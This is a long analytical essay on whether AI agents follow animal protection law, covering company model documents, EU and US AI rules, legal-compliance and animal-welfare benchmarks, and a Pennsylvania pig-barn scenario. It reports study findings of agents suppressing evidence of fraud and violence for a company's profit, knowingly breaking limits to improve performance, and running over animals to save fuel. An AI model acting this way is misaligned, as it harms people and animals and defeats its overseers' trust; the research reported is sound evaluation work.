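### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic takes a different approach with its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the character and values that the company wants Claude to have, and is written mainly for Claude. Anthropic uses it in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance. It covers the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built only to run farm machinery could be one of these, if Anthropic ever made one.

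According to an essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Claude's constitution contains only seven absolute prohibitions. They concern catastrophes and grave crimes, such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction, and none is about animals. In almost everything else, Claude has to weigh competing values. The essay, which sums up this instruction as "weigh these, good luck", counts at least fourteen of them, including the rule of law.

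In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to ask what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position. Such a professional normally obeys the laws that govern the work, but the law is still something to weigh against other considerations. An agent that weighs it could, in principle, decide that a customer's urgent problem matters more than a minor rule on cage sizes, while a strictly law-following agent would keep to the rule.

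Weighing can also help animals, because the constitution treats the law as incomplete. Anthropic says that human conscience and ordinary decency act as a backstop when the letter of the law would allow something morally catastrophic, or when the law itself gets worse, and it wants Claude to do the same in its work. Supporters of animal rights would call industrial farming such a catastrophe. Most governments and consumers evidently disagree, and the constitution does not settle the question.

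Anthropic asks Claude to take account of the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, but doesn't specify which beings those are. A calf is a strong candidate, while a shrimp is more doubtful. The wording could also cover AI systems if they turn out to have interests.

On the livestock journey, this might lead Claude to object to the heat in the truck before it reaches the legal limit. Claude would probably still plan the rest of the trip if the manager insisted, since Anthropic wants it to raise concerns but generally respect the decisions of the people it works for. Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not want its model to report people to the authorities on its own initiative, at least for now.

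Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec has, if anything, widened the contrast between OpenAI, which relies on rules, and Anthropic, which relies on character. For animals, rules are more predictable where a clear statute exists, but character is more useful where there is none. Both approaches depend on training, which doesn't always produce the behaviour a company describes.

### "Lawlessness" in the EU code

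The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most capable ones, which it describes as having systemic risk. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in its final form in July 2025, to show that they comply, but those that do not sign it must still obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

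Independent experts drafted the Code in several rounds. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included "lawlessness" among the model propensities that might create systemic risk. The term remained in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and in the final text. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists it alongside misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance and discriminatory bias.

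Under the Code, a model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar situation would have. This is the fictive approach, which judges an AI's act as if a human had done it. The definition doesn't list specific crimes, so it should cover animal cruelty. At the kennel, a person in the agent's situation would have controlled the heating, been able to see the temperature readings, and had a duty not to let the dogs freeze. The phrase "in a similar situation" also helps a little with choosing the imaginary human, since it suggests someone with the agent's actual powers rather than a contractor who looks after only the boiler.

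The second part of the definition covers disregard for the legally protected interests of the persons affected. The dogs are not persons, so it does not cover their own interests, but it does cover their owners' interest in getting them back alive.

Signatories to the EU code agree to consider lawlessness as one possible source of a systemic risk, such as people losing control of an AI system, but they do not promise to build law-following models. If a model had a slight tendency to ignore animal transport rules and this seemed unlikely to lead to a risk on that scale, the company could note the tendency and release the model.

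### Two words about animals

The Code also mentions "non-human welfare" in an appendix to the safety and security chapter. It appears in a list of example risks that companies might identify, near the environment, economic security and democratic processes. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman found that the AI Act does not mention animals, so the phrase must have come from the Code's drafters or from people who commented on the drafts. The chairs invited comments through a survey, workshops for AI companies and working group meetings, and credit this feedback with "substantial changes" to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

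The Code's reference to non-human welfare requires very little of signatories. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks its model could pose, analyse them and decide which are systemic. The Code mentions non-human welfare as something to consider when drawing up that list. A company that considers it and concludes that the risk is not systemic has done what the Code requires.

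A company could easily reach that conclusion. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must arise from the model's most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If a model gave farmers across Europe slightly worse advice on lameness in dairy cows, millions of cows could suffer, but to call the risk systemic the company would have to argue that this suffering affects society as a whole. If it did, the Code would require it to work out how the harm could happen, test the model and decide whether the risk was acceptable. Animal advocates could reasonably cite the two words to press companies to do this.

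The Code's disclosure rules may be more useful. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes what a signatory must report about how its model should behave, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly suggest that developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow, although the Code does not require a list of laws.

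How much a regulator would learn depends on the level of detail reported, which the same analysis identifies as an open question. A company could report that its model should "comply with applicable laws" without telling the EU's AI Office whether that includes the rules on hens. Another open question in the analysis is which system prompt a company must provide, since one model can run with many. This could matter a great deal for animals, because if a farm software company writes its own system prompt, the model's developer may never know whether it names the relevant welfare laws, and so may have nothing to report.

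According to BCLP, signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act also counts serious harm to property or the environment as a serious incident. If a model caused the deaths of 50,000 chickens, the signatory might therefore have to report them as a loss of the farmer's property.

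### Murder, assault, extortion and theft

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB-53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must be involved in one of the ways the statute lists, such as acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

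This is also the fictive approach. In part of a sentence, California described a kind of conduct by comparing it with a human crime, without making AI systems capable of murder or giving them any duties. SB-53 shows that lawmakers are comfortable with this simpler method, though O'Keefe's case for placing duties on AI agents themselves may be right in the long run. Murder and theft both depend on what the offender intended, but the statute does not explain how to decide what the imaginary human intended.

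Animal cruelty is not among the four crimes, although it can be a felony in California. The definition covers animals only as somebody's property. An AI agent that sold other people's cattle and kept the money would commit theft. One that threatened to turn off the ventilation in a company's pig barns unless the company paid would commit extortion. In both cases the statute would measure the harm in dollars. At $2,500 a head, an agent would have to steal 400,000 cattle to reach $1 billion. An agent that ran the barns and let the pigs suffocate to save electricity would commit none of the four crimes, however many pigs died.

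New York's RAISE Act has a similar list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much broader, covering AI conduct that would be any crime in the state's Penal Law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Even that would have missed most cruelty to animals, because New York, whose 1867 cruelty law became a model for much of the country, keeps its main cruelty offences in a separate statute, the Agriculture and Markets Law.

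Adding animal cruelty as a fifth crime would be easy to draft but would achieve almost nothing by itself, because the harm would still have to include more than 50 human casualties or $1 billion in lost property. A legislature that wanted to cover animals would need another measure of scale, such as the number of animals that died or suffered. These statutes also only require developers to plan for and report dangers, not to build models that refuse to commit the listed crimes.

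### Whom the texts bind

The texts differ in whom they bind as well as in what they cover.

| Text | Duty to obey the law | Animals | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model should stay within applicable law | No specific protection in the rules on law and harm | OpenAI's models, through training |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model weighs the rule of law with other values | The model weighs the welfare of non-human beings | General-access Claude models, through training |
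| EU Code of Practice | None for the model; companies consider "lawlessness" as a source of risk | "Non-human welfare" is an example of a possible risk | Companies that signed |
| California's SB-53 | None for the model; companies plan for conduct that resembles four crimes | Only as property | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on the largest |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB-53 | Only as property | Large developers of frontier models, from January 2027 |

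The two company documents come closest to law-following AI because they set rules for the model's own behavior, but they are also the easiest to change. OpenAI has rewritten its rule on obeying the law at least twice since 2024 without needing anyone's permission. An animal charity that found a model helping to break a welfare law could complain to the company, but it would have trouble suing over a breach of the Model Spec, which is not a contract with the charity.

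None of the five texts binds the kennel or the farm. Their owners must still obey animal protection law, but they can choose which AI model to use. An owner who finds one company's model too strict about the treatment of hens can look for another.

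## What tests of AI models show about obeying law and treating animals

A company can tell its model to respect the law, but only tests can show whether the model does. To apply an animal protection statute, an agent has to know that the statute exists, work out what it requires in a given case, and follow it even when breaking it would save money. Researchers have measured these abilities in other areas of law, such as copyright and unemployment insurance. Others have measured how models treat animals when nobody mentions the law.

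### Knowing the rule

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 language models on 162 legal tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 performed best overall. Its answers were correct 82.2 percent of the time when it had to explain how a legal rule applied to a set of facts, but it scored only 59.2 percent when it had to recall a rule.

Models have improved since then. On the *LegalBench* leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI, as updated on October 13, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56 percent, and the next nine models scored within two points of it. These overall scores combine rule recall with five other kinds of task, so a model could score well and still recall rules poorly.

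Recall matters most for obscure welfare rules. A language model tends to recall what its training data repeats, and people write far more about murder than about floor space for hens. Guha and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. On several tasks, GPT-3.5 did better when the prompt spelled out the legal rule than when it only named the rule, possibly because those rules were rare in its training data. On other tasks, spelling out the rule made no difference. An agent that can recall the cruelty statutes well might still plan the 40-hour cattle run because the Twenty-Eight Hour Law was missing from its training data.

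An agent with search tools could look the rule up if it suspected there was one. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. That law is a reasonable stand-in for cage-size rules because it is technical and varies by state. Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58 percent right and the LexisNexis tool got 64 percent. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50 percent.

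Westlaw's tool often reported laws that a state did not have, while LexisNexis's found only 29 percent of the laws that existed. A farm agent that relied on Westlaw's tool might refuse a lot of lawful work, and one that relied on LexisNexis's might miss most of the rules that protect the animals. STARA, a university research tool that tracks definitions and cross-references in legal codes, had a measured accuracy of 83 percent. Its real accuracy was 92 percent, because some of its apparent mistakes were laws that US Department of Labor attorneys had missed.

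Even the best agents still fail to give fully correct answers to about half of harder questions. For Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, practising lawyers wrote research questions, and agents answered them using case law and web searches. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best result, answering 55.29 percent of the questions fully correctly and scoring 90.58 percent with partial credit. Across all models, only 28.4 percent of answers were fully correct, and this fell to 20.7 percent on questions that involved reconciling several authorities or jurisdictions.

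A partly correct legal analysis does little for an animal. An agent that finds a state's cruelty statute but overlooks the exemption for customary farming practices may be wrong about whether an act is legal, even if it gets nearly everything else right.

Laws also change after a model's training ends. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), ChatGPT-5.1 answered questions about recent amendments without looking anything up. It reached the right outcome about 40 percent of the time, worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, and none of its legal reasoning was correct. Models seldom expressed uncertainty and usually applied the old provision with confidence. A farm agent should therefore check the current text of a rule even when it can recall the rule well.

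### Obeying the law on the job

Hernandez Delgado cites a study of the laws of war in which most models refused nearly all blatant requests for illegal help. Agents do much worse when the user asks for something innocent but the agent could break the law while doing it.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 innocent requests from imaginary organisations in the European Union, each of which an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The laws concerned data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct, but not animals. The models acted lawfully in 38.1 to 55.3 percent of runs. These models are now old, and the test had a technical weakness. In the worst category, the models used the necessary tool in only about 30 percent of trials, so the researchers had to discard the rest.

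Lichkovski and colleagues also put the relevant EU articles into the system prompt of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with an instruction to comply. This made almost no difference, which casts some doubt on Kolt and colleagues' suggestion that developers could name the relevant areas of law in the system prompt.

A more active method seems to work better. In *Statutory AI* (2026), a model identifies the legal topic of a request, then criticises and revises its answer using the relevant articles of law. This cut harmful content by 52 to 59 percentage points. However, the experiment measured harmful text, and revising an answer may be easier than giving up a cheaper way of doing a job.

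The most useful of these tests for animal law, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), had 11 models choose a picture for a web page, a T-shirt or a slide deck. The files included matched pairs of similar photographs, one free to use and the other under copyright. A model could tell them apart by opening a small file with the copyright notice. It could always do the job legally, and the only extra work was checking.

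When the user said nothing about copyright, the agents chose a protected picture in 38 to 50 percent of runs. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced this to between 10 and 25 percent. In a comparison study, 176 people chose a protected picture 36 percent of the time without a reminder and no more than 7 percent of the time with one. Telling an agent to obey the law therefore helps a lot, but the agent still commits many violations that a person would have avoided.

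Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the violations. In about 45 percent, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25 percent, it opened the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes assuming that the user must have bought the rights to everything in the folder. In about 10 percent, it recognised the problem but put the user's wishes first.

An agent ordering eggs for a Californian supermarket would have much the same task. Eggs from caged hens look like any other eggs, so the agent would need the supplier's paperwork to find out whether Proposition 12 allows their sale. Its most likely mistake would be to order the eggs without reading the paperwork, or to assume that the supplier had already made sure they complied with the law.

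When users in the copyright experiment dismissed licensing, all seven proprietary models committed fewer violations than when users didn't mention it, possibly because even a dismissive mention drew attention to the issue. The four open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, chose protected pictures in 52 to 67 percent of runs. A farmer who wanted an agent that ignores welfare rules might have more success with one of these models.

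Agents may also act as AI henchmen, breaking the law to protect their principal. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which most of the leading agents chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime for the sake of a company's profits. An agent that will cover up violence against a person is hard to trust with a farm's records of pig deaths.

### How models treat animals

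Early tests of models' attitudes to animals relied on written answers. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) found that the GPT models of the time did not reject speciesist practices, which discount an animal's interests because of its species. Prompts against speciesism only partly helped.

Later tests are broader. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, AnimalHarmBench (2025) uses a language model to grade answers to questions about many kinds of harm to animals, and MANTA (2026) adds three rounds of pressure on the tested model to abandon its position. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wrote 26 questions on subjects such as farming, research and fictional species. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly on these questions.

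In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues found that models reliably recognise speciesist statements but often fail to condemn them, especially statements about farmed animals. An agent with this tendency could still follow a clear rule on cage sizes. The tendency is more of a problem for cruelty statutes, because an agent that gives little weight to a pig's suffering will consider more of that suffering justified.

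Two newer tests measure what agents do. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, ten models book trips for users who never mention animal welfare. In one of the 13 scenarios, the user wants a cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would avoid animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 only 19 percent. The comparison with chance is rather harsh, because the researchers designed each request so that a harmful option matched it best.

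The same models avoided exploitation more often when their system prompt described a travel company that cares about people, animals and places. The increase ranged from 17 to 77 percentage points, with an average of 48.

Publicity also seemed to matter. The agents were more likely to avoid an activity if animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion about it. They avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but camel rides in Morocco only 2 percent. The correlation is uncertain because there were only 13 scenarios, but it fits the evidence on legal recall. Few people write about camel rides as a welfare problem, and even fewer write about the rules on resting cattle.

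*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a case that a cruelty statute might cover. Nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can either drive over it, which uses no extra fuel, or swerve, which usually uses two extra units. The tractors have more than enough fuel. All nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so they were evidently able to use the controls.

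One briefing included a line saying that the models' morality would count towards their score, but it didn't define morality. With this briefing, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over animals in 3 of 712 encounters and GPT-4o mini in 162 of 164. Without that line, the six reasoning models with comparable results drove over animals in at least 84 percent of encounters, and Terra did so every time. In its written reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from calling a pig "a living creature" to calling it "just an obstacle".

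An instruction to obey the law could replace the line about morality, but Brazilek and colleagues did not test one. In many places, deliberately crushing a pig to save a little fuel would probably be a crime. Mice and opossums might have less protection, since some cruelty statutes exclude pests. All nine models already made a similar distinction, driving over wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps partly because farm animals are worth money.

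The moral instruction became less effective when the prompt also included four lines about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of driving over animals rose from about 3 to 18 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from about 4 to 39 percent. A real farm agent's system prompt would probably contain pages of such operating instructions, and a sentence about welfare law could lose its effect in the same way.

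At least some models were also less likely to swerve when swerving used more fuel. Sonnet 5 hit 17 percent of the animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 39 percent when it used eight. A law-following agent should normally swerve in both cases, although a statute that forbids only "unnecessary" suffering may leave some room to consider the cost of fuel.

A model that does well in one of these tests may do badly in another. Of the four models that took both the travel agent test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the most consideration for animals in the first but killed the most animals in the second.

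### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every statute, so a law-following agent would have to extend what it learned from some laws to others. Evidence on whether models can do this is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older version of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases much like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits.

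*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), on the work of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is less optimistic. It reports that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

Both accounts could be right. Kutasov and colleagues show that some kinds of training carry over better than others, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. For animal statutes, it seems safer to plan around Lindsey's assessment, because a developer teaching respect for the law would probably start with fraud, privacy and violence, which are very different from rules on hen cages. Adding some animal cases to the training would take little effort, and the developer would rely less on uncertain carry-over from other areas of law.

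In *HarvestBench*, the line about morality cut the rate of driving over animals by more than 80 percentage points in five of the six reasoning models. But all the models also took corn from a neighbour's field, and the line had no significant effect on that. Brazilek and colleagues suggest this is because the tractor stopped in front of each animal, so the model had to decide what to do, but nothing stopped it at the fence.

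This was an effect of instructions, and training may have different effects. Still, a farm agent could have the same weakness. It might obey the law when it faces an explicit decision about an animal but overlook the law when choosing a cheaper heating schedule.

Even an agent that recognises a legal problem may go ahead, as some did in the copyright experiment by Hui and colleagues.

### A test that combines law and animals

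None of these tests shows whether a model obeys an animal protection statute, because the two that test agents' actions towards animals don't check whether those actions are legal, and the tests of legal compliance don't involve animals. Researchers could combine the two kinds of test fairly easily.

The new test would use matched tasks in which the same act is legal in one place and illegal in another. For example, an agent might have to plan housing for 500 pregnant sows at the lowest cost, using either gestation crates or more expensive group pens. In one version the farm is in Florida, which bans the crates, and in the other it is in a state that allows them. The versions are otherwise identical, and the agent can complete the task with either type of housing.

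An agent that avoided crates in the Florida task might be following the law, or it might avoid crates everywhere. Comparing its choices in both tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

| Type of agent | Chooses crates where they are legal | Chooses crates where they are illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to law and animals | Often | Often |
| Law-following, with no further concern for animals | Often | Rarely |
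| Concerned for animals whatever the law | Rarely | Rarely |

The difference between the two rates would measure how much the law changes the agent's choice. If an agent chose crates in 90 percent of runs where they were legal and in 30 percent of runs in Florida, where they are banned, the law would have lowered the rate by 60 percentage points. The agent would still have violated the law in 30 percent of the Florida runs.

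An agent could fail in Florida because it did not know about the ban or ignored it. To find out which, the researchers could repeat the task with the text of the law among the agent's files, and ask the model in a separate conversation whether the crates are legal. Better search tools would probably solve the problem if the violations disappeared once the agent had the text, but they would not if the agent knew the law and chose crates anyway.

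Other versions could test for henchmen by varying the fine and the chance of an inspection, which should not affect a law-following agent's choice. The researchers could also borrow the reminders, time pressure and dismissive instructions from *Copyright-Bench*. A demanding cost target would add the kind of pressure used in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which tests whether agents knowingly break a limit to improve their performance figures.

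Place names could distort the results. A model might avoid cages in California because it associates the state with animal welfare, not because it knows the law there. Some pairs should use invented counties with invented ordinances, and the researchers should switch which county has the ban. These pairs would not test whether the model recalls real laws, so the set would need real laws as well.

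The number of different laws would matter more than the number of runs. Lichkovski and colleagues expanded 60 handwritten requests into 600, but their estimates for most models still had margins of error of eight or nine percentage points. Fifty pairs covering housing, transport, slaughter and wildlife trade would be a sensible start, particularly if they included ducks and fish as well as the animals people write about most.

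Lawyers would have to write the answers, check them against the statutes more than once, and update them when the laws changed. They should also keep some tasks secret because, as the Institute for Law & AI warns, benchmarks can leak into the data developers use to train future models. Some farm managers should do the same tasks, to show whether an agent would obey the law more or less often than the people it might replace.

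## An AI running a barn under a US state anti-cruelty law

Suppose a company in Pennsylvania uses an AI agent to run its pig barn. The agent sets the ventilation, orders the feed, decides how many pigs go in each pen, and books the contractors who castrate, treat and transport them. Farms in 2025 and 2026 already use machines for parts of this work. Automatic controllers run fans and feed lines, SoundTalks microphones monitor pigs for coughing, and CattleEye's cameras monitor dairy cows for signs of lameness. Most such products control one piece of equipment or alert a person, whereas this agent does most of a barn manager's job.

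Federal law leaves nearly all of these decisions to the states. According to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms*, no single federal law expressly governs how farmers treat animals on the farm, although the Organic Foods Production Act addresses it to some extent for organic producers. The federal transport and slaughter laws apply only after animals leave the farm, and both exclude poultry, which make up 98 percent of the animals that Americans raise for food. Bills to limit veal crates in 1989 and to prohibit cruelty to farm animals in 2008 never reached a vote. An agent running a broiler barn, which raises chickens for meat, could therefore do almost anything to the birds without breaking a federal welfare law.

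### What Pennsylvania forbids

Pennsylvania rewrote its anti-cruelty statute in 2017. The statute has three main offences (*Purdon's Pennsylvania Statutes and Consolidated Statutes*, on animallaw.info). Neglect means failing to provide for an animal's basic needs, including food and water, clean shelter and necessary veterinary care. Cruelty means ill-treating, overloading, beating, abandoning or abusing an animal. Aggravated cruelty means torturing an animal, or killing or seriously injuring it through any neglect or cruelty. Torture includes causing severe and prolonged pain by burning, crushing or wounding.

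All three offences apply to "a person", so the AI agent itself cannot commit them. Under the fictive approach, the agent should avoid whatever would be an offence if a human barn manager did it. Neglect requires a "duty of care" but not ownership, so a manager who owns no pigs can be guilty. The statute does not specify who has this duty, but whoever controls the food, water and air of 2,000 pigs is a strong candidate.

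The statute also doesn't define "animal", which matters if the barn holds chickens. The clause on spreading disease lists "animal, fowl or honey bees", which suggests that fowl are not animals. But the ban on transporting "an animal" cruelly has an exception for poultry in crates, which would be unnecessary if poultry were not animals. The better reading is that chickens count. An agent that read only as far as the disease clause could wrongly conclude that the statute's protections for animals don't cover a barn of 25,000 birds.

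*In re Private Criminal Complaint Filed by Animal Outlook* (Bowes, 2022), a Pennsylvania Superior Court opinion, sets out the mental state required for each offence. Cruelty requires at least recklessness, which means disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that grossly departs from what a reasonable person would do. Aggravated cruelty requires intent or knowledge. Neglect that injures an animal, or puts it at imminent risk of serious injury, also requires recklessness. Any other neglect is a summary offence, the least serious kind, and prosecutors don't have to prove any mental state.

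The rule for summary neglect is easy to apply to an AI agent because nobody has to decide what the software knew or intended, only whether the pigs had water. But a summary offence carries a fine of $50 to $750, up to 90 days in jail, or both, so a developer who required the AI to follow only the laws against serious crimes might leave it out. That would be a mistake, since neglect covers much of what can go wrong in a barn.

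### The exemption for normal farming

None of the three offences applies to activity in a "normal agricultural operation". The statute defines this as the normal practices that farmers use "year after year" to produce animals and crops for market. Bowes states that even a farmer who tortures an animal must be acquitted if the practice is standard in the industry.

The opinion concerned a dairy farm where an undercover worker for the charity Animal Outlook reported 327 incidents over about two months in 2018. According to the charity, workers had burned the horns off calves without anaesthetic, used a tractor bucket to push and drag cows that could not stand, and given animals repeated electric shocks. The district attorney declined to prosecute and later argued that the farm had presumably used its methods for years. Bowes called this test of what is normal absurd, because it would make one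 farmer's lifelong habit lawful even if everyone else in the industry had always rejected it.

The test is whether the whole industry accepts a practice. On dehorning, the charity's vet and the vet who advised the police both described pain relief as standard. The court therefore ordered the district attorney to let the charges go forward for the dehorning, the rough handling of cows that could not stand, and the excessive shocks and tail-twisting. This was a preliminary ruling, not a conviction. The court said the two-year time limit for prosecution might be a problem but did not decide that question.

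O'Keefe and colleagues find it appealing for an agent to predict how a court would decide, but the agent would have had only two earlier Pennsylvania cases that discussed this exemption to go on. An agent that instead predicted prosecutors' decisions would have gone ahead with the dehorning. Leahy (2023), who directs Animal Outlook, argues that farm animals fall outside cruelty laws more because of poor enforcement than because of how the statutes are drafted. The dairy case supports this, at least for practices that the industry itself rejects, but the drafting is the obstacle when the industry accepts a practice.

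In the most recent count available, from 2022, the Animal Welfare Institute found that 37 states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws. Wolfson had found 28 in 1996. Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Statutes* shows that Pennsylvania's exemption is unchanged in the 2026 code. Six states, including California and New York, have no exemption for farm species, for common practices or for conduct that other laws permit. Even in these states, farm animals may have less protection because a court can decide that ordinary farming is neither unnecessary nor cruel. *Factory Farming & the Fight for Enforcement* (Craig, Paxton and Dunn, 2025) therefore describes words such as "unnecessary" and "cruelly" as implicit exemptions.

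Pennsylvania's exemption does not cover cruel transport, which is a separate offence, so an agent that books a truck cannot rely on what hauliers normally do. Under the statute, transporting live poultry in crates does not count as cruel if the load is no more than 15 pounds per cubic foot, which an agent could check for every load. Ten six-pound chickens, for example, need at least four cubic feet.

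### Routine is not the same as humane

New Jersey's legislature, unlike Pennsylvania's, used the word "humane". In 1996 it told the state's Department of Agriculture to write standards for the humane treatment of livestock. Anyone who followed the standards would be presumed not to have broken the cruelty law. The Department defined "humane" as "marked by compassion, sympathy, and consideration for the welfare of animals", and then allowed all "routine husbandry practices", meaning techniques that veterinary schools, agricultural colleges and government farm advisers commonly taught.

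Animal charities and several farms sued. In *New Jersey SPCA v. New Jersey Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey struck down the exemption for routine practices. It gave two reasons. First, New Jersey's legislature had required humane practices, and the Department could not treat these as equivalent to the "normal" or "accepted" practices that other states exempt. Second, the Department had left its own decision to the colleges without checking what they taught, or whether their teaching had any aim beyond productivity. The court would probably have accepted a short list of schools whose courses the Department had reviewed.

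The court also rejected permission to dock the tails of dairy cattle, because the evidence of any benefit was too weak. It accepted that the Department could reasonably find that castration, trimming hens' beaks and trimming turkeys' toes can be humane. But it faulted the rules for these procedures, which required only that a "knowledgeable individual" perform them so as to "minimize pain", and defined neither phrase. Under those rules, a farm might insist on veterinary training or accept someone who had once watched the procedure.

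An agent told to hire a "knowledgeable individual" could decide that any contractor with a website qualifies. The court suggested that the Department could instead require a course at a particular institution or a demonstration by a vet. An agent can check for a certificate much more reliably than it can judge whether a stranger is knowledgeable.

After the court struck down the permission for tail docking, farmers could still dock tails if doing so did not violate the ordinary cruelty law, but the practice was no longer presumed lawful. The Department later rewrote its rules to allow tail docking only when a vet does it for an individual animal. The court let the rules on narrow crates for pregnant sows stand, according to *NJ Court Upholds Farming Practices Questioned by Animal Rights Groups*, a report by the swine vets' association AASV. The legislature banned those crates in 2023, according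 to ASPCA's *Farm Animal Confinement Bans by State*.

Vermont also has a conditional exemption, which covers only husbandry practices that "minimize pain and suffering" (Corradi 2026, *Cruelty for Me but Not for Thee*). It is an offence in Vermont to restrain livestock in a way that is detrimental to their welfare, and the state's supreme court has held that prosecutors need not prove intent. Corradi argues that the state could therefore act against battery cages, veal crates and tie stalls, in which farmers chain dairy cows by the neck. This reading is plausible, but no court has yet decided what "minimize" requires in the cruelty statute. Under other laws, Vermont's courts have asked for reasonable, concrete steps to reduce a harm.

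The Animal Welfare Institute includes both New Jersey and Vermont in its 37 states. An agent that knew only that a state had a farming exemption would not know whether it could legally put a sow in a crate there.

### Five instructions

The owner of the Pennsylvania barn sends the agent five instructions. The table shows how a law-following agent would probably respond if it treated cruelty law as binding and applied the law to itself as if it were a human manager.

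| Instruction | Offence if no exemption applies | Normal farming? | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop feeding the sick pigs in pen 14 | Neglect, perhaps aggravated cruelty | No | Refuses and keeps feeding them |
| Keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn around in | Arguably cruelty | Yes | Carries it out |
| Have the piglets castrated without pain relief | Probably cruelty | Yes | Carries it out |
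| Wait until Monday to call a vet, to avoid the weekend fee | Neglect, if the care is necessary | Depends on the illness | Refuses if a competent farmer would call now |
| Cut ventilation at night to a level no farm has tried | Depends on the effect on the pigs | No | Refuses if it expects serious suffering |

The owner might answer the first refusal by claiming that every pig farmer does this. Some Pennsylvania horse owners tried a similar defence in a 1993 case that Bowes summarises. Their horses were underfed and had serious untreated illnesses. The owners argued that horse farmers normally neglect animals they intend to sell for dog food. The court found little evidence that this was standard practice, or that the owners were in that business. An agent should likewise require better evidence than the owner's word, since the owner is saving money on feed.

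The agent could still offer to have the sick pigs killed. The Animal Welfare Institute lists killing sick animals with blunt force as a common practice on factory farms. So the law may protect the pigs in pen 14 from starving without giving them a right to treatment.

Whether the agent would insist on pain relief depends on what is standard in the industry. It would book a contractor to castrate piglets without anaesthetic, because this is common. If it ran a dairy barn, it would refuse to have older calves dehorned with a hot iron and no anaesthetic, because dairy farmers have adopted pain relief as their standard. The law draws this distinction regardless of which animal suffers more, and it protected the calves no better than the piglets until the dairy industry changed its practice.

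The weekend vet call is the hardest of the five. Pennsylvania requires "necessary" veterinary care, but a vet does not always have to provide it. In the dairy case, the trial court accepted that trained workers could treat a displaced stomach themselves. But an untreated infection can kill a pig by Monday, and the vet's fee does not change whether the pig needs care. If farmers routinely waited in such cases, the exemption might apply. To find out, the agent would need to know what pig farmers do about a particular illness on a weekend, and few manuals are likely to include that.

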